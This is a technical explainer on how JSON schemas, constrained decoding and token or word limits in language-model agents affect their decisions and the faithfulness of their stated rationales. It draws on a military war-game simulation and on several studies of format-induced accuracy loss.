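# Structured JSON output and reasoning-length caps in language-model agents: effects on decisions and on what stated reasons reveal

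## How a model's text becomes an agent's action

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. A language-model agent puts such a model inside a software loop, the agent pipeline, which prompts the model, reads its output, carries out the action named in it and returns the result to the model. Because the model produces only text, other software has to find an instruction in that text and act on it, whether the agent is editing a file, booking a flight or ordering a strike in a war game.

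Ordinary software has trouble processing free prose, so developers usually require a model's output to follow a fixed form, most often JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text notation for labelled fields and lists. A schema defines the fields, types and allowed values that the output must have. In many agents, the schema requires a short reason, called the rationale, followed by a list of permitted actions. Developers also limit the number of words in the rationale, the length of the whole output, and the number of actions or turns. They do this mostly to save money and keep the software from breaking, but the limits also constrain the text in which the model makes its choice and gives its reason. This has led to disputes over whether the limits change what an agent decides and how far a reader can trust the rationale as an account of the decision.

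### One day in a simulated crisis

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a war game in which every stage of the pipeline is easy to see. Eight "nation agents", named after colours and all running on the same model, choose on each of 14 simulated days among 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack.

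1. The pipeline assembles a prompt. One part stays the same: it gives the model the role of military and foreign-policy decision-maker for, e.g., Purple, lists the actions with a line on each, and sets out the JSON format. The other part is a daily briefing with the nations' profiles, the past actions that Purple may know about, a summary of their consequences, recent changes in resources and the day's number.
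2. The model generates its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and appends it, and the process repeats. The same briefing can therefore lead to different actions on different runs.
3. A parser, which is ordinary code, turns the finished text into data. An output that the pipeline cannot read as a valid action is a parse failure, and a fallback rule determines what happens then (a retry, a skipped turn, a default action).
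4. The simulation carries out the actions of all eight nations at once. Each action raises or lowers figures such as military capacity or GDP. A separate language model, the "world model", writes a summary of the consequences.
5. The summary and the new figures go into the next day's briefing, and the loop starts again.

An answer from Purple in this format might look like this (the content is invented, the field names and action names are those of the study):

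```json
{
  "reasoning": "Orange is expanding and White already backs us. A defence agreement deters Orange without an attack; trade with Yellow keeps our economy steady.",
  "actions": [
    {"action_name": "Establish agreements on defense and security cooperation",
     "target_nation": "White", "content": ""},
    {"action_name": "Negotiate trade agreement with other nation",
     "target_nation": "Yellow", "content": ""},
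    {"action_name": "Message",
     "target_nation": "Orange", "content": "We will talk if your forces withdraw."}
  ]
}
```

Only the "actions" list affects the simulated world. If someone deleted the "reasoning" string after the model had finished, the same treaties would follow. The rationale can therefore influence the decision only during generation.

### Why the order of the fields matters

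The probability of each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it. When the model in the sample reached the first action name, its input therefore included the sentence about deterring Orange. Rivera and colleagues put the reasoning first so that the actions would follow from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through the situation in writing before answering. They also wanted material for a qualitative reading of the models' justifications.

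If the two fields were swapped, the model would write the actions first, and the rationale could only describe or defend them. Putting the rationale first allows it to influence the actions but does not guarantee that it will. The briefing alone may already make one action overwhelmingly likely, in which case the rationale may only lead up to that action.

The same one-way rule holds between turns, but earlier text reaches a later turn only if the pipeline copies it into the prompt. Rivera and colleagues list past actions and their consequences among the contents of the daily briefing, but not earlier private reasoning. By that description, Purple's private reasoning on Monday can affect its choice on Tuesday only through what it did or wrote to others on Monday.

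Developers can lose the intended order of fields without noticing, because JSON parsers accept fields in any order. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, which enforces a schema on GPT models' output, returns fields in the order the schema lists them. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the equivalent for Claude models, puts required fields before optional ones. If a developer lists "reasoning" first but leaves it optional, and makes "actions" required, the actions will come first. To prevent this, Anthropic recommends marking every field as required.

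### Asking for JSON and enforcing it

The simplest method is requested JSON, where the prompt asks for the format but nothing enforces it while the model generates. Rivera and colleagues used this method, with a prompt that contains a template of the two fields and the instruction "Respond only with this JSON, nothing else". A model can still add an opening sentence, leave out a bracket or invent an action.

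JSON mode, an older setting in OpenAI's API (the interface through which developers' software reaches the models), ensures that the output is valid JSON but not that it follows a particular schema. An output with a field named "plan" instead of "actions" would still pass. The prompt also has to ask for JSON. OpenAI warns that without that request, the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit.

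Constrained decoding goes further by blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break the schema. The provider first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are allowed. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this method for their structured outputs. The guarantee covers the output's format but not whether its content makes sense. For example, a schema can restrict "target_nation" to the eight colours, but it cannot make the model pick the nation it has just discussed. Anthropic's guarantee also excludes the capitalisation of values from a fixed list, so a pipeline that requires an exact match with an action name could reject a choice that differs only in capitalisation.

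In a forced function call, the developer describes an action as a function with named arguments, and an API setting makes the model answer only by filling in those arguments. Forced calls often occur together with constrained decoding, which the provider may use to enforce the arguments. The forced call adds a requirement to act, since the model cannot answer in prose.

When a developer enforces an output format, the prompt usually asks for that format too. Anthropic, for example, automatically adds a system prompt explaining the expected format whenever a developer turns on structured outputs. Any change in the agent's behaviour could then come from the added instructions or from the blocked tokens. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two by running the same format-requesting prompt with and without the constraint. It did not include the constraint without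 a format request in the prompt, because that combination produced incoherent text.

### The masking rule

Constrained decoding comes down to one formula. Let *p* be the model's probability for the next token *x<sub>t</sub>*, given all the text before it, and let *v* equal 1 if the grammar allows that token at that point and 0 if it does not. In the form that Lee and colleagues give, rescaled so that the probabilities again add up to 1, the rule is

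$$p_{\text{masked}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; v(x_t)}{\sum_{y} p(y \mid x_{<t})\; v(y)}$$

Suppose Purple's output has reached the opening quotation mark of an action name, and only five tokens have any real chance of coming next (the numbers here are invented).

| Next token | Where it leads | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | "Wait" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Start | "Start formal peace negotiations" | 0.05 | 0.10 |
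| Execute | one of five attacks on the list | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Request | "Request mediation", not on the list | 0.40 | 0 |
| Consult | "Consult allies", not on the list | 0.10 | 0 |

The probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to 0.50, so the rule divides each by 0.50. This doubles every one of them, including that of "Execute", and "Wait" stays twice as likely as "Execute". All the allowed tokens share the 0.40 that was on a request for mediation, in proportion to their original probabilities, instead of it going only to peace negotiations, the closest allowed option.

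A second, less obvious effect arises because the rule checks only whether a token is allowed now, and ignores what the model would be likely to write after it. Every action in Rivera and colleagues' list that begins with "Execute" is an attack, from a cyberattack to a full nuclear attack. Suppose that of the 0.15 on "Execute", 0.12 belonged to "Execute a ceasefire", which is not on the list, and only 0.03 to attacks. The mask allows "Execute" because it is a valid opening, but once the software has drawn it, only attacks can follow. The chance of an attack rises from 3% without the mask to 30% with it. Discarding invalid action names whole and rescaling only the valid ones would give 0.03 divided by 0.38, or about 8%. Grammar-aligned decoding methods aim for this second result, but sampling exactly this way is intractable, so they approximate it.

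The numbers are deliberately extreme. When the prompt lists the actions, a capable model normally puts little probability on other names, so the mask changes little. The example also doesn't describe what happened in the war game, because the OpenAI models that Rivera and colleagues used are older than GPT-4o, the first to support OpenAI's schema enforcement. Enforcement can also introduce a different kind of failure. In August 2024, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who described failures under JSON mode and structured outputs as "rarer but more catastrophic" because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

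### The rationale and the reasoning trace

The field that Rivera and colleagues named "reasoning" is a rationale. It sits inside the JSON, the pipeline receives it in full, and the prompt sets its length. Reasoning models, now the standard kind, generate a longer text, the reasoning trace, before they begin the answer. The trace also consists of tokens and conditions what follows, but developers seldom see it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. Developers can request a summary, written by a different model, and newer models return an empty field unless they do. OpenAI's API does not show reasoning tokens either, though OpenAI bills for them, according to its guide to reasoning models.

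The models in the 2024 war game, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, could work things out before choosing actions only in the rationale field. A current reasoning model writes a reasoning trace first, so it may have made its decision before it starts writing the JSON. The order of the rationale and action fields then matters less for the choice, but it still affects how the rationale reads, since a rationale written after the actions has to fit them.

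Provider settings can remove or restrict either text. Where Anthropic accepts a forced function call, the response starts with the call and contains no trace, so a developer who forces an action to get tidy output also removes the reasoning before it. Some models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, reject both forced calls and requests to turn thinking off. Claude Haiku 5.5 lets developers turn thinking off at most effort levels, but Anthropic warns that the model can then skip a tool call it needs if the developer also requests JSON output. Anthropic gives no figures, but it is describing a format setting that changes what an agent does.

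Anthropic notes that asking for the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning in a rationale field might lead to a refusal, and advises asking for a short explanation instead. Rivera and colleagues ask for "your private thoughts about your situation" in theirs, so someone rerunning their prompt on a recent Claude model might have to change that wording.

### Limits on length, effort, actions and steps

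Five different settings can make an agent brief, and they work in different ways.

| Setting | What it bounds | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap | All tokens generated for one response, hidden reasoning included | Generation stops at the cap, finished or not |
| Word limit | One piece of text, such as the rationale | The prompt asks; the model may overrun |
| Effort setting | How much the model tends to reason | It shifts behaviour without fixing a number of tokens |
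| Action limit | Actions in one turn | The prompt asks, or the schema or pipeline enforces |
| Step limit | Turns or tool calls in a whole task | The pipeline stops or pauses the loop |

A token cap is the only hard bound on length here, and on reasoning models it covers the reasoning trace as well as the visible output. A rationale of 250 English words takes over 300 tokens and a few actions perhaps 150 more, so a cap of 600 would have been ample for the models of 2024. For reasoning models, OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting. If the model reaches the cap before it finishes, the API marks the response "incomplete", and the response may contain no visible text, although the developer still pays for the reasoning.

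Anthropic handles the case in much the same way. Its *Stop reasons and fallback* states that a response that hits the cap carries the stop reason "max_tokens" and may end in the middle of a function call. The response counts as successful, so a pipeline that checks only for errors will miss the truncation. Constrained decoding doesn't prevent this, because the output can follow the grammar at every step and still stop before the JSON object is complete. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, published when the feature launched, likewise states that the output matches the schema unless the model refuses or something interrupts the response. If the schema puts the reason before the actions, a cut inside the JSON removes the actions first and may leave the reason intact.

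Anthropic's *Steering thinking* points out that the cap applies separately to each request in a loop of tool calls, so it does not limit the cost of the whole turn. The same guide describes effort as soft guidance. At the lowest level, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, and no level guarantees a reasoning trace on every request. The first request after new user input typically carries most of the reasoning, while later requests that only process tool results may have none. Two actions in the same task can therefore rest on very different amounts of reasoning under the same setting. OpenAI's effort scale runs from "none" to "max", but GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none".

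A word limit in a prompt is still only a request. An OpenAI help article shows the usual practice of combining a prompt that asks for about 80 words with a cap of 120 tokens. According to the article, the separate "verbosity" setting influences detail but doesn't impose a hard limit. Schemas help little because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic directly supports a maximum string length, although a regular expression could serve as a crude substitute.

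Action limits are easier to enforce, at least at OpenAI, where a schema can cap the number of items in a list. Anthropic does not support that constraint. Its software development kits move the limit into the field's description, as an instruction the model may not follow, and some of them also check the finished output. The war game allowed up to three actions a day plus any number of messages, so even an OpenAI schema would need separate lists for actions and messages. Rivera and colleagues relied on the prompt, which was inconsistent. Its opening and closing lines state the limit of three, but a comment inside the JSON template reads "as many actions per day as you want".

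The loop sets the limit on how many steps an agent can take. The war game ends after 14 days, and the agents' prompt includes this limit. For web search and other tools that run on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic pauses the loop after 10 rounds by default and returns the unfinished turn. The developer can send that turn back to continue.

### A 250-word limit and a 30-word limit

Rivera and colleagues asked for private reasoning "in under 250 words". Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted their design and code to study the choice of targets in an air war. Drinkall's daily prompt asks for fewer than 30 words of reasoning, followed by the list of actions. (The 250-word limit in Drinkall's prompts applies to the world model's summaries.) Like Rivera and colleagues, Drinkall aimed to encourage chain-of-thought reasoning for strategic deliberation. Thirty words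 leave room for about two short sentences, the length of Purple's sample answer.

Comparing the two studies cannot isolate the effect of rationale length, because they also differ in other ways. Drinkall used six nations instead of eight, a catalogue of 30 actions that included ten strikes on civilian or dual-use targets, a scenario that opens with a large-scale surprise offensive, and three newer models (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1). Gemini-2.5 belongs to a family of models that can reason before answering, so it may have reached its decision partly outside the 30-word field. The studies also measured different outcomes, escalation in one and civilian harm in the other.

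Neither Rivera and colleagues nor Drinkall tested the effect of their word limits. Rivera and colleagues did test how sensitive their results were to the prompt, running ten simulations of each of eight versions on three models. Some versions, for example, removed messaging, past actions or national goals, or presented the situation as only a simulation. They mostly found no statistically significant differences. All eight versions kept the 250-word limit. Drinkall varied only the model and the region of the conflict. Isolating the effect of the limit would require changing only the number of words the prompt specifies, with the same model, scenario and action list.

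## Two views on whether JSON lowers accuracy

Most experiments on output formats ask a model questions with known answers, both with and without a required format, and compare how many it gets right. Some researchers conclude from the results that a required format weakens reasoning, because the model has to satisfy the schema while it is still working out the answer. Others conclude that the format has no effect or even helps, and that poor prompts explain the reported losses. Little of the evidence comes from agents. A format that makes a model worse at arithmetic might also make it worse at choosing among the 27 actions of a war game, but nobody can mark those choices right or wrong.

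### The original claim

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a structured format. The three reasoning tasks were GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths word problems, Last Letter, which asks for the last letters of several names joined together, and Shuffled Objects, which asks who holds what after a series of swaps. The study also used four classification tasks with fixed sets of answers, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses for a patient. The main models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, LLaMA 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all small or old by today's standards. Every schema had two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, much like an agent's rationale and action list.

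Tam and colleagues compared freeform output with requested JSON, JSON mode and delayed formatting, in which the model answered in prose and then converted its answer. They ran nine versions of each prompt because models react to small changes in wording. A second language model extracted the final answers so that unusual phrasing would not count as an error. The table gives average scores in per cent for freeform output, then for requested JSON.

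| Model | GSM8K | Last Letter | Shuffled Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 → 89.2 | 65.4 → 77.0 | 58.2 → 65.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 → 49.3 | 56.7 → 25.2 | 20.4 → 20.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 → 23.4 | 57.7 → 56.7 | 36.6 → 49.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 74.7 → 48.9 | 70.1 → 28.0 | 27.0 → 15.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 → 84.2 | 56.8 → 39.0 | 49.4 → 50.5 |

Accuracy fell by more than ten points in seven of the fifteen comparisons and rose by more than ten in two. Scores also varied widely across prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 25.2% on Last Letter with a standard deviation of 29 points across the nine prompts, so the wording of the request mattered about as much as the format.

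Parse failures account for part of the drop in accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell by 63 points, but 60% of its JSON outputs were malformed. LLaMA 3 8B's result on Last Letter is better evidence of a loss in reasoning, because its score fell by 42 points even though only 0.15% of its outputs failed to parse. An agent pipeline can retry after a parse failure, but it will carry out a wrong action if the JSON is valid.

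The most striking results came from JSON mode on Last Letter, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.8%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.7% and LLaMA 3 8B 7.6%. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's loss came from the order of the fields. Every one of its responses put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning came too late to help. Stricter formats did not always do worse. On GSM8K, LLaMA 3 8B scored 65.4% in JSON mode and 48.9% with requested JSON.

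### Small models: valid objects with wrong contents

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, where the case against enforced formats is strongest. Ray defines the tax for a model *m*, a task *t* and a constrained format *c* as the accuracy lost relative to a baseline format *b* on the same problems:

$$\text{Tax}(m,t,c;b) = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{Acc}(m,t,b) - \text{Acc}(m,t,c)\bigr)$$

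Because of the cut-off at zero, a format that raises accuracy shows up as no tax at all, and Ray reports such gains separately.

In the main experiment, Ray gave three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters 1,000 synthetic problems each, in arithmetic, letter strings, object tracking, logic and tool arguments. He compared asking for JSON with constrained decoding under a schema that held only the answer. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that satisfied the schema but contained a wrong answer rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

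The effect of enforcing JSON on a pipeline's accuracy depends on its parser. In arithmetic, when JSON was only requested, the models gave the right answer 32.2% of the time, but just 3.3% of outputs were both correct and valid. With enforcement, both figures were 5.3%. A pipeline that rejects every malformed object would therefore have done slightly better with enforcement, while one that can extract answers from broken JSON would have done far worse. Across all tasks, the share of outputs that were both usable and correct fell slightly with enforcement, from 12.0% to 11.0%.

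Ray's second experiment is closer to an agent's work. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a request for a meeting into a calendar call, with fields for the date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. The share of correct calls fell from 91.5% under requested JSON to 48.0% under constrained decoding. All 200 outputs were valid in both conditions, so parsing cannot explain the difference. All 104 failures under constrained decoding had the wrong duration, and 102 had no other error. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a 180-minute booking, which a calendar would accept.

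The errors are concentrated in one numeric field, which suggests a local fault in how this model, tokenizer and decoder handle a number more than a general loss of ability. Ray does not establish which of these it is, and the calendar test covers only one model. In the main experiment, SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate under constrained decoding because it did so badly when only asked for JSON. Its score also depended on which serving software ran it.

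### When a schema blocks the action

A format can also change an agent's behaviour more directly, by affecting whether it uses its tools. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, began with a fault in a working agent that analyses enquiries from foreign buyers. The agent was supposed to search the web and a knowledge base, then return its analysis in a JSON schema, but it stopped searching when the schema was switched on.

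They reproduced the fault by running each model in three conditions: tools only, schema only, and both together. Six open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download), with 20 to 397 billion parameters, called a tool in every tools-only run but never when the schema was added. GPT-5.4-mini, the one closed model, used its tools in every run. Telling the open-weight models in the prompt that they must search made no difference, and neither did an API setting that requires a tool call. A schema of one to three fields had the same effect as one of more than twenty.

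The masking rule explains this. Qwen models begin a tool call with a special tag that starts with an angle bracket, but a JSON object must start with a brace. Li and colleagues traced the serving software's code and found that the schema's grammar set the tag's probability to zero. The software therefore can't draw the token that would start a search, however high a probability the model gives it. This also explains why fine-tuning on as many as 6,000 examples did not help, since training changes the model's probabilities and the mask then overrides them. In a discussion of *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* on Hugging Face, a reader suggested that the model's attention shifts to syntax. One author replied that the evidence pointed to decoding instead.

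Valid JSON can contain an angle bracket inside quotation marks, contrary to what Li and colleagues state, but a tag there would only be part of a field's contents. They inspected the mask only for the Qwen format, so its role in the other model families is an inference. The main comparison uses one enquiry about LED strip lights, run five times per condition, although more than 200 further queries to one Qwen model also produced no tool calls.

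The outputs would have parsed without errors. One model filled the field for the buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results", and others set a field named "need_search" to true and then did not search. When the developers let the agent use its tools first and applied the schema in a second call, it searched every time and still returned valid JSON. This shows that a format can stop an agent from acting, but it is not evidence that JSON impairs reasoning. A pipeline like Rivera and colleagues' would not have this problem, because its actions are fields of the JSON.

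Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowMind*, describe a similar breakdown. Their agents solve a task with tools and then write down the steps as a reusable workflow. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B under four ways of organising this work, with and without an API setting that forces valid JSON. All four failed with the setting and three succeeded without it, on what appears to be a single test case. They think the setting suppressed the prose reasoning that a small model needs around its function calls. But the runs without it also had a parser that could extract JSON from mixed text and retry after errors, so the comparison does not isolate the setting's effect. The setting may also have caused the failures by blocking the tag the model uses to call tools.

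### The reply from the makers of Outlines

Kurt wrote *Say What You Mean* as a reply to Tam and colleagues on behalf of dottxt, the company behind Outlines, an open-source library for constrained decoding. dottxt reports more than 65 million downloads of Outlines in *Your schema is a contract. We enforce it*, the launch notice for its structured-output API. Kurt's employer therefore has a commercial interest in the answer, but Kurt published the code, and readers can check most of the objections against Tam and colleagues' data.

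Kurt's general argument is that a model can generate anything a program can parse. If a pipeline will search the output for a pattern anyway, enforcing that pattern during generation only removes outputs that the pipeline would have thrown away. This is a good argument for constrained decoding, but masking can also shift probability between the outputs that remain, as in the ceasefire example above.

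Kurt's most damaging objection concerns the prompt in the recorded JSON-mode run of LLaMA 3 8B on Last Letter. The instruction was "You must use the tool", with no mention of JSON, the two fields or which tool to use. The model's 7.6% accuracy in that condition is therefore weak evidence about the effect of formats. The objection does not apply to the results for requested JSON, where the prompt spelled out the schema and the same model's accuracy still fell from 70.1% to 28.0%.

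Better parsing would have widened the gap between freeform and JSON output that Kurt wanted to close. Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the answers. On one set of recorded freeform outputs, a strict search pattern found the right answer in 35% of cases, Claude in 57%, and a more tolerant set of patterns that Kurt wrote by hand in 61%. Claude's extraction had thus slightly understated the accuracy of freeform output. The 35% result is still a reason for caution among developers, because a pipeline without a tolerant parser or a second model loses many correct freeform answers to oddities such as hyphens between letters.

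Kurt also objects that JSON mode is not the same as enforcing a schema. That is correct for OpenAI's API, but Tam and colleagues tested schema enforcement separately with GPT-4o-mini. The model scored lower with an enforced schema than with freeform output on GSM8K (91.7% versus 94.6%) and Shuffled Objects (81.8% versus 82.9%), and higher on Last Letter (86.1% versus 83.1%). These differences are small compared with those in the table, and most are smaller than the variation between prompts.

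Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks with LLaMA 3 8B and reported a gain from structure on each: 77% to 78% on GSM8K, 73% to 77% on Last Letter and 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects. The prompt behind the "unstructured" 73% on Last Letter already asked for JSON and showed an example, so the four-point gain measures only the effect of enforcing the format. When Kurt compared prose with and without an enforced pattern on that task, the gain was two points, from 66% to 68%. With 150 questions, these gains amount to about six and three answers, respectively.

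The enforced JSON also had an advantage because its schema allowed only answers of exactly four letters, which ruled out some errors. This restriction may have caused a few wrong answers to be scored as correct. Researchers who later checked the Last Letter test found five questions whose official four-letter answer was wrong and whose correct answer had five letters.

Kurt's rerun shows that LLaMA 3 8B can do well in JSON. With a worked example, the correct chat format and the reasoning field placed first, it scored 73% on a task where Tam and colleagues had measured 28%. The two sides mean different things by a fair prompt. Tam and colleagues gave each format a comparable instruction and no example, while Kurt wrote the best JSON prompt he could and then varied how the format was enforced. A developer who writes prompts carefully will get results closer to Kurt's.

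### A causal test with GPT-4o

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, addressed the complaint about unequal prompts. They wrote freeform, JSON, XML and YAML instructions from one template, each asking for reasoning and then an answer, and tested GPT-4o with them on eight datasets. They also varied the role the instructions gave the model, such as chef, detective or judge. They found and corrected the five faulty Last Letter answers. They report that format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

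Yuan and colleagues test three formats on eight datasets, which makes 24 scenarios, and count each scenario twice, at the 5% and 10% significance levels. Format had a significant effect in two of the 24 scenarios at the 5% level and in three at the 10% level. JSON's only significant effect was on Shuffled Objects, where accuracy fell from 99.2% to 96.5%. One of the other effects was an accuracy gain from YAML on Last Letter.

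Their method starts from pairs. Each question has a freeform answer and a JSON answer, and only the questions on which one is right and the other wrong matter. If *b* questions go from right to wrong under JSON and *c* go from wrong to right, McNemar's test computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and calls the effect significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84. Yuan and colleagues pool these tests over the different roles, run a similar test for the effect of the role itself, and use the outcomes to choose among five causal diagrams. In one diagram only the format affects the answer, in another only the instruction does, in a third neither does, and in the remaining two both do.

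This design can rule out some rival explanations. The experimenters set the format and used the same questions each time, so harder questions in one format cannot explain a difference between formats. The shared template removes most differences in wording. Pooling over roles guards against a result that holds only for one phrasing of the instruction.

"No causal impact" here means that a test found no significant difference, which does not show that an effect is absent. A test on a small dataset can miss a sizeable effect. On a set of 40 questions about running computer networks, accuracy rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, and that still counts as independence. The causal diagrams do not solve this problem, because they depend on the same tests.

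JSON can change many of an agent's decisions while barely changing its accuracy. Suppose that, among 200 questions, JSON turns 12 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones (the numbers are invented). The formula gives 4 divided by 22, or about 0.18, which is far from statistically significant, yet the format has changed the outcome on more than a tenth of the questions. These changes largely cancel out in a benchmark score. But if JSON makes an agent attack in one crisis where it would have negotiated, and negotiate in another where it would have attacked, its behavior has changed in both. Yuan and colleagues tested only accuracy, so their result doesn't show that decisions stay the same.

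Their main experiment also used requested JSON, so it did not test constrained decoding. In a separate run, GPT-4o returned its JSON through function calling. Format had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level on one of eight datasets, Last Letter, where JSON raised accuracy from 94.0% to 97.1%.

### Where the views part

The choice of model explains much of the disagreement. When Yuan and colleagues repeated their experiment on smaller models, requesting JSON lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K from 84.1% to 60.3%, even though they excluded questions with malformed outputs. GPT-oss-20B, a small reasoning model, went from 99.3% to 98.9%. GPT-4.1 is larger but still fell from 98.5% to 85.9% on Shuffled Objects, so size alone does not prevent the loss. OpenAI's o3, a larger reasoning model, showed no significant effect on any of the three datasets tested. That fits the idea that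 a format does less harm when the model has already reasoned outside it, although some of these tasks may be too easy for a small loss to show in such models. None of these accuracy comparisons includes a frontier model from 2026.

Results also differ by task. In choosing among the 49 diagnoses, all five of Tam and colleagues' main models did better with requested JSON than with freeform output. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 41.6% to 60.3%, and reached 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps by narrowing the possible answers, but this can't fully explain the gains, because requested JSON doesn't prevent the model from giving any answer. On a task about recognising stereotypes, the scores of Claude 3 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B fell. An agent's turn resembles both classification and reasoning tasks, because the agent chooses from a list but may need several steps of reasoning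 about what other nations will do to choose well.

When Tam and colleagues asked for JSON on GSM8K without prescribing any fields, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.7%, up from 49.3% with prescribed fields, and Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0%, up from 23.4%. Both were close to their freeform scores. LLaMA 3 8B recovered only part of its loss. For two of the three models, then, JSON syntax itself lowered accuracy very little, and most of their loss came with the prescribed fields. The prescribed schemas were tiny, and these accuracy comparisons did not test anything like the much larger schema needed for a war-game turn with up to three actions, each with a target and some content.

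The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest about whether reasoning should come first. Kurt's schema begins with a reasoning field limited to 250 characters, or about 40 words, which is enough to spell out the last letters of four names. Ray's largest accuracy losses came from schemas without such a field. In a smaller study of four models, Ray found that 26.8% of answers were correct with an answer-only schema, 36.5% with a schema containing a rationale and an answer, and 40.7% with delayed formatting. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) likewise delay the format constraint, letting a model reason freely until it generates a trigger token.

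Ray's calendar test does not fit this pattern. The request stated the duration, so the model only had to copy a number. It still got the number wrong in more than half of the enforced outputs, and putting a reasoning field first would not obviously have helped.

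## Where the accuracy loss comes from and what removes it

A drop in accuracy after a developer turns on JSON output has at least four possible causes. The request for a format may change how the model works, for example by making it write less. Masking may push the output away from what the model would otherwise have written. The schema may force an answer before the model has finished reasoning. JSON also uses extra tokens, so the output may hit its cap before the answer appears. Each cause needs its own remedy. A better decoding algorithm cannot help a model that has run out of tokens, and if the schema has no field to reason in, raising the cap won't help either.

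### The same prompt with and without masking

In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues compared freeform answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed ones (GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). They measured reasoning on MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options) and ZebraLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles), and prose writing on a fourth benchmark. The schemas had two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer.

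Correct answers counted even if the output broke the format, so parse failures do not explain the losses. On MATH-500, however, a rule-based marker missed many correct answers wrapped in markup. Using a language model for marking instead reduced the measured loss from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

The main comparison used the same prompts, each requesting a specific format, with and without constrained decoding. The table shows the percentage-point change from freeform accuracy for the open-weight models with reasoning traces turned off. The middle columns average over the three reasoning benchmarks and all four formats.

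| Model | Freeform accuracy | Request only | Request and mask | MATH-500 in JSON, request only | MATH-500 in JSON, request and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 | −6.3 | −9.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 | −11.9 | −22.8 |
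| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

Requesting the format in the prompt lowered average accuracy from 61.5% to 57.3%, and masking lowered it further to 55.7%. Lee and colleagues also tested each of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format for significance. Of the 39 that showed a significant effect, 36 showed one from the prompt alone, and masking added to it in 12 of those. The other three showed an effect only from masking. Lee and colleagues conclude that the prompt causes most of the loss and that better decoding can recover little of it.

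That conclusion fits the average over formats better than it fits JSON. In the two mathematics columns, the request costs 6.6 points on average and the mask another 4.3. For Qwen3-32B and SmolLM3, masking nearly doubles the loss. A pipeline that needs valid output may still come out ahead with the mask, which raised the share of valid JSON from 65.0% to 96.2% at a cost of 2.1 points of accuracy. (Masking rules out malformed text, so most of the remaining invalid outputs probably hit the cap of 8,192 tokens.)

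It is less clear why merely requesting a format lowers accuracy, but length is one clue. Among about 110,000 pairs of answers, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the freeform ones, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers became wrong most often where the format had changed the length most, in either direction. This correlation is consistent with the model skipping steps when it fills in a template, but doesn't establish that it does. Describing the format in more detail or adding two worked examples to the prompt did not remove the accuracy loss.

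About a quarter of the correct freeform answers became wrong when the model had to use a format (24.1% without masking and 25.9% with it). The net loss in accuracy is much smaller because other answers changed from wrong to right. The format did not cause all of these changes. Lee and colleagues randomly sampled one answer per question, so two freeform runs would also differ on some questions.

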